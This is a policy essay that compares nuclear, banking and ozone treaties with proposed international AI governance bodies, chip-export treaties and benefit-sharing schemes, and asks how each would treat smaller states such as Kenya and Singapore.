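The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) relies heavily on trade restrictions for enforcement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge explains that members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to a country that doesn't comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the IAEA did not have a model agreement for thorough inspections until the early 1970s.

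The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has protected smaller states fairly well. Very few countries have built nuclear weapons since 1968, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built its own. Members also got access to reactors and nuclear medicine. But the nuclear powers' promise to disarm has no deadline. The American stockpile has fallen from more than 31,000 warheads in 1967 to fewer than 4,000, yet all five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty still have weapons, and China is building more.

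Kenya and Singapore have less say than France. Trager and colleagues note that the IAEA's board reserves seats for the ten states with the most advanced nuclear technology. Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cover only the states without nuclear weapons.

An AI treaty that used a cut-off date to decide which countries count as frontier states would fix the list at an arbitrary moment. France might qualify because of one good model from Mistral, while Singapore could never join, however safe its developers became. A fairer treaty would admit any state that met the safety standard. It would also set deadlines for whatever the leading states promised in return, because the other states give something up as soon as they sign.

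### Rules for banks

Central banks from a group of rich countries, including France, set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974. In 1988 the committee agreed on how much capital, mainly shareholders' money, a bank needs to absorb losses. The bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and adds up the results, and its capital must be at least 8% of the total.

The original risk weights favoured members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Loans to their governments had a weight of zero, while foreign-currency loans to most other governments had a weight of 100%. A bank that lent the French government $100 million therefore needed no capital for the loan, but one that lent the Kenyan government the same amount in dollars needed $8 million. Long-term loans to a bank in Singapore had a weight of 100%, while those to a bank in Turkey, an OECD member, had a weight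 of 20%, regardless of either bank's financial health.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has no legal power over anyone, yet more than 100 countries have adopted its standards. They did so because their banks wanted to do business abroad and because the International Monetary Fund and World Bank assess countries against the committee's principles. Singapore got a seat in 2009, after the financial crisis had exposed weaknesses in the original members' supervision of their own banks, but Kenya still doesn't have one.

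The history of the Basel banking accords suggests that voluntary AI standards could bind smaller states almost as firmly as a treaty. If American and British officials agreed on a test for frontier models, banks and insurers elsewhere might start to require it. Kenya would save the cost of developing its own. But nobody would have asked whether the test works in Swahili, and Kenya might wait decades for a chance to change it.

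### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had done most of the damage and had more money to replace the chemicals. The protocol therefore gives later deadlines to developing countries that consume little of them. For CFCs, the general deadline was 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

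In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol added a fund to which only the richer countries must contribute. It pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. If a Kenyan factory needed $1 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, and the equipment would save it $200,000 in running costs, the fund would pay $800,000. Seven rich and seven developing countries sit on the fund's executive committee. If they can't all agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can outvote the other.

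The protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that have not joined. China and India joined only after the fund was created, and every UN member now belongs. Of the three precedents, this one treats smaller states best on all four tests.

China and India could win those terms because they were able to make enough CFCs to undo everyone else's cuts. Kenya has no comparable threat in AI. Its strongest bargaining point is that a country without rules could become a haven for careless developers, which gives the leading states some reason to pay for Kenyan oversight. Affordable substitutes for CFCs also helped, whereas no developer has a safe model that can do everything a dangerous one can. Later deadlines would suit only some duties. Kenya could reasonably have five extra years to set up a regulator, but a Kenyan developer shouldn't have five extra years to release models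 that help people make pathogens.

### Who takes part today

Most countries have had little part in the main international statements on AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reports that 44 countries had joined one or two and 24 had joined three to six. The 118 countries that had joined none included nine of the 60 leading countries in AI.

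The count makes the imbalance look somewhat worse than it was. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7 countries, including France, could have joined all seven. The sample also left out two UN General Assembly resolutions and a recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. Countries did not count as participants just because they belonged to the EU or the African Union. Kenya was not one of the 118 countries that had joined none of the initiatives, because it had signed the AI safety declaration at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

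The table shows where the three example countries stand now.

| Arrangement | France | Singapore | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Equal seat | Equal seat | Equal seat |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Member | Member | Member |
| G7 | Member | Not a member | Not a member |
| US–China dialogue | No seat | No seat | No seat |

The UN Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said the Dialogue gave "every country a seat at the table". More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent in views beforehand. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments evidently care about access at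 least as much as protection.

The Dialogue can't make binding rules, however. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States, which has the most frontier developers, rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. Kenya can therefore use its equal seat to try to persuade others, but it can't vote to impose rules on OpenAI.

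A scientific panel provides the Dialogue with evidence. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve independently of any government or company. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair it. The panel published its first report five days before the Dialogue. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the central difficulty is that conclusive evidence of a danger may arrive too late for governments to act on it. Rich states can pay their own experts to judge uncertain evidence, so a free and independent assessment is more useful to Kenya than to France.

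The report also found that many developing countries depend on systems "they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt" (WAM, *AI moving faster than governments can keep up*, 2026). This is a failure of both access and protection, because a ministry that can't examine a model has to take the developer's word for its safety.

The network of AI safety institutes could help with inspection. Belfield lists France and Singapore among the governments that agreed to form it in 2024, and Kenya took part in its first meeting that November. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that other institutes could avoid repeating work if they saw British and American research and testing methods early. It adds that the UK and US also have limited capacity and would benefit from the help. Such exchanges can give smaller members influence. In 2025 Singapore and Japan led a joint exercise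 that tested models in ten languages, including Swahili. But learning how to test a model doesn't give a member the right to test one before its release, and the network can't stop a release.

The most powerful states have meanwhile started to talk without the others. Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two countries had agreed to a regular dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

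The dialogue between the United States and China could protect Kenya more than anything the UN has done so far, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese. But Kenya would depend on the goodwill of both countries. If a Chinese model began to attack telephone networks in Nairobi, Beijing might warn Washington through the new channel, but Bessent mentioned no channel for warning other countries. The United States and China could easily fix this by promising to pass on any alert that concerns a third country.

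China has also proposed a body that smaller states could join. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. His proposal left open how members would vote and who would pay. If China hosts the organisation, pays for it and supplies most of its models, a country such as Kenya could gain access to the models but have little say in the organisation's decisions. Belfield recalls a similar proposal from France, where Anne Bouverot, who organised the 2025 AI summit in Paris, had called for a world AI organisation with power to set binding standards.

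### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of developers. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum safety standards and was able to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to export AI chips to them. Two of the proposal's 12 authors worked at Microsoft.

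Under one version, each certified country would issue three kinds of licence. One would cover frontier models, with an example threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the figure in American state laws, and another would cover the firms that train them. The third would cover operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, who could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms. A fairly small data centre would meet that threshold, so even a country without an AI developer might have something to license.

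Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor their firms, though they would still have to impose penalties themselves. The savings could be large. If a national monitoring agency cost $30 million a year, and one shared team could serve 30 countries for $150 million, each would pay $5 million instead of $30 million. There is a precedent in civil aviation. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, the UN's aviation agency arranged for experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train people there.

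The plan is weaker on how much say smaller states would get. Trager and colleagues want a board that includes states with and without frontier developers. But they accept that powerful states may not join unless they get more influence, and mention permanent seats and votes weighted by economic output as ways to give it to them. With votes weighted this way, France would have about 25 times as many as Kenya.

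Inspection would be unequal too. Under the plan, the United States would monitor its own developers, because it would not want international staff to learn OpenAI's trade secrets. In some cases it could recommend a standard without revealing the technical reasons. A Kenyan data centre might have foreign inspectors while Kenya had to trust American officials' word about OpenAI. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since leaked methods could help reckless developers everywhere, including in Kenya's neighbouring countries. But Kenya would still be more open to inspection than the United States, which creates most of the risk.

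Trade restrictions would enforce the rules more reliably than diplomacy. Countries are often reluctant to punish a rule-breaker because each would rather leave the expense to others. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to write trade restrictions into their own law in order to be certified. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and stopping them would take political effort. This automatic enforcement is also dangerous for states that fail certification. A Kenyan flower exporter that planned its shipments with a model from an uncertified country could lose its European customers if customs officials read the rule broadly.

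Kenya is already subject to one of the plan's models, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), without being a member. The FATF sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. France and Singapore are members, but Kenya belongs only to an associated regional body. The FATF put Kenya on its "grey list" in February 2024, which tends to make foreign banks more careful about doing business with a country.

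Singapore's main risk is having to take sides. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* says that the plan could begin with just a few major players. If those were the United States and Europe, and they refused to certify China, Singapore would have to choose between two groups of trading partners. Singapore would also join after others had written the first rules, as it did with the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision.

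The plan covers only civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also leaves out military rules, partly because governments often don't publish them. A small state could therefore have full protection under the plan and still be exposed to military models it knows nothing about.

### An agency, a chip treaty and an allied project

Belfield would stay closer to the nuclear model. His International AI Agency would set standards, monitor individual developers and data centres, and promote access to AI. Under a treaty he calls the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not sell large numbers of advanced chips to countries that failed to meet the agency's standards. The treaty would need active support from only a few governments, such as those of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because their companies dominate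 the supply chain. A country could not evade the treaty for long by hoarding chips, because they soon become outdated.

Belfield admits that critics could accuse the treaty of creating an unfair divide, as they accuse the NPT. He thinks large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He answers that American export controls already restrict the world market, and the treaty would at least offer excluded countries a way back into it.

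That answer works better for China, which can't buy the best chips at all, than for Kenya. Washington withdrew its planned cap on Kenya's chip imports in 2025, so the treaty would impose a new condition on Kenya. The treaty also lacks an important part of the nuclear bargain, the nuclear powers' promise, however vague, to give up their weapons some day. The leading states would have to follow safety rules, but they would not promise to share or limit their lead.

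In the last part of Belfield's plan, the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together on computers in the United States. Allies would share the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and in return could use the models online or receive copies for licensed organisations at home. Belfield compares the project to the F-35 fighter aircraft, whose partner countries get different levels of access according to what they pay. He thinks the US government would probably make the final decisions after notifying or consulting the other partners, who could complain or leave.

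Belfield's list of countries to invite to the project includes France but not Kenya or Singapore, although Singapore belongs to the network of safety institutes. He discusses access for poorer countries only in a footnote, where he says that their bargaining power needs more research. France would pay a great deal for limited influence, while Kenya and Singapore would neither pay nor have influence. They might still be protected if the project replaced a careless race between companies. But late in the plan, chipmakers might sell their newest chips only to the project, and Singapore then could not build a competing model even if it had the money.

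### Sharing the benefits

A smaller state with no say in an international AI arrangement might still receive some of the leading states' gains. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes two arguments for sharing them. One is that everyone bears some risk from AI and so should share the rewards. The other treats benefit sharing as a deal, as in the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries that supply genetic resources get something in return. The second argument is more likely to persuade a reluctant government, but it helps only states that have something to offer.

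*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) gives three motives for sharing: to support economic development, to let poorer countries shape their own technology, and to strengthen alliances. It also distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, giving access to finished systems, and sharing the money AI earns.

The form of the aid matters a lot to the access test. Free use of Claude would help Kenyan clinics at once, but it could end as suddenly as access to Fable did in June 2026. A data centre in Mombasa would provide more secure access, though it would need electricity and trained staff. Money is the most flexible form of aid, but also the easiest for a donor's parliament to cut. Given the choice, a country might ask for open-weight models and the computers to run them, if the models were safe to publish.

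*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems for people the industry serves badly. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, and work with local businesses and governments to find out what users need. Commercial developers have little reason to perfect a model for a language whose speakers can't pay much, so the Collaborative could fill a gap.

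Funding it would require a larger commitment than most donors have made. Bouverot also called for a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. A 1% levy on the $764 billion that the five big American technology companies may invest in 2026 would raise $7.6 billion, or about $1.10 for each of the nearly seven billion people in developing countries. The money would buy more if spent on a few shared regional centres, but Kenya would then depend on whichever neighbour hosted them.

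McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that programmes to spread AI can worsen dependence. The UN's plans rely heavily on private investment and expertise, so they may tie poorer countries to the large companies whose power the UN's own panel worries about. McNeil's warning applies most to free access and least to equipment that a country owns and can maintain, though even that equipment would probably use Nvidia chips.

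### Building models together

Smaller states could instead pool their money to build their own frontier model. An early plan of this kind, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), would create a joint project by treaty. States otherwise left out of the technology race could influence its direction, and the treaty would divide the benefits among members. Security would limit equality among members, since the project might have to choose its researchers partly through background checks.

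Belfield considers a version without the United States. It could combine Dutch chipmaking machines, factories in Taiwan and South Korea, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He cites reports from 2024 that the European Commission was considering up to €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years, which could form the core of such a project. But he doubts that the East Asian members would defy Washington while they rely on it for defence. He sees the plan mainly as a threat to make the United States treat its allies better.

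Even €100 billion might not be enough to build a frontier model. Over five years, that is €20 billion a year, well under half of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing power alone in 2026. But the members may not need the best model. One that was nine months behind would handle most of what a hospital or a tax office needs AI to do. The US government could not simply switch it off, although it could still block sales of new American chips to the project.

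If a group of countries with a combined economic output of $10 trillion split a bill of $10 billion a year in proportion to output, France would pay about $3.3 billion, Singapore $570 million and Kenya $135 million. Each would pay 0.1% of its output, but Kenya has far more urgent uses for the money, so an exemption like the one in the ozone fund would be fairer. Votes in proportion to payment would give France a third of the votes and Kenya little more than 1%. The ozone fund's double majority would protect the poorer members better but would slow decisions.

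A pooled project would benefit France most, because it has engineers, nuclear power and an existing AI developer. Singapore could contribute money and testing expertise, and would gain a supplier that neither Washington nor Beijing controlled. The case for Kenya joining is less clear, because a guaranteed right to run an open-weight model might give it nearly the same access for much less money. The project would also add another developer to the competition. Unless it was more careful than its competitors, its members would gain independence by increasing a risk that non-members also face.
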